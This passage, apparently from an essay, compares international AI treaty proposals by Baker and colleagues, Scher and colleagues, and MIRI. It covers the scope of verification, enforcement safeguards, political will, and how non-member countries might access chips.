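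A body that can read training code and switch off data centres could abuse its power. Baker and colleagues would limit verification to very large users and require several parties to approve any enforcement. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could use parts of their treaty for repression, but argue that the alternative is worse, because ten people or fewer might control superintelligence built without a treaty. This argument is persuasive only to readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Other readers would have to accept a real risk of surveillance to avoid a speculative risk from superintelligence, and would find Baker and colleagues' narrower scope more reassuring.

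Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist. They suggest that the United States and China begin with modest steps such as tracking their own chips, opening secure channels between officials and notifying each other of major training runs. MIRI adds that political will can appear suddenly after a crisis or a near miss. This has happened with other dangers, so it makes sense to have a draft ready, but it doesn't show that anyone will sign it.

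Baker and colleagues point out that a country outside the agreement could still rent its chips to someone inside it. They would use export controls and energy policy to keep AI hardware in cooperative countries. Scher and colleagues would let outsiders rent monitored chips in member countries, though they say members could also forbid this. Responding separately to the objection that outsiders would carry on, MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access wouldn't need everyone to join. This is plausible if both the United States and China are members. Without China, Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up after only about six months of an American pause.
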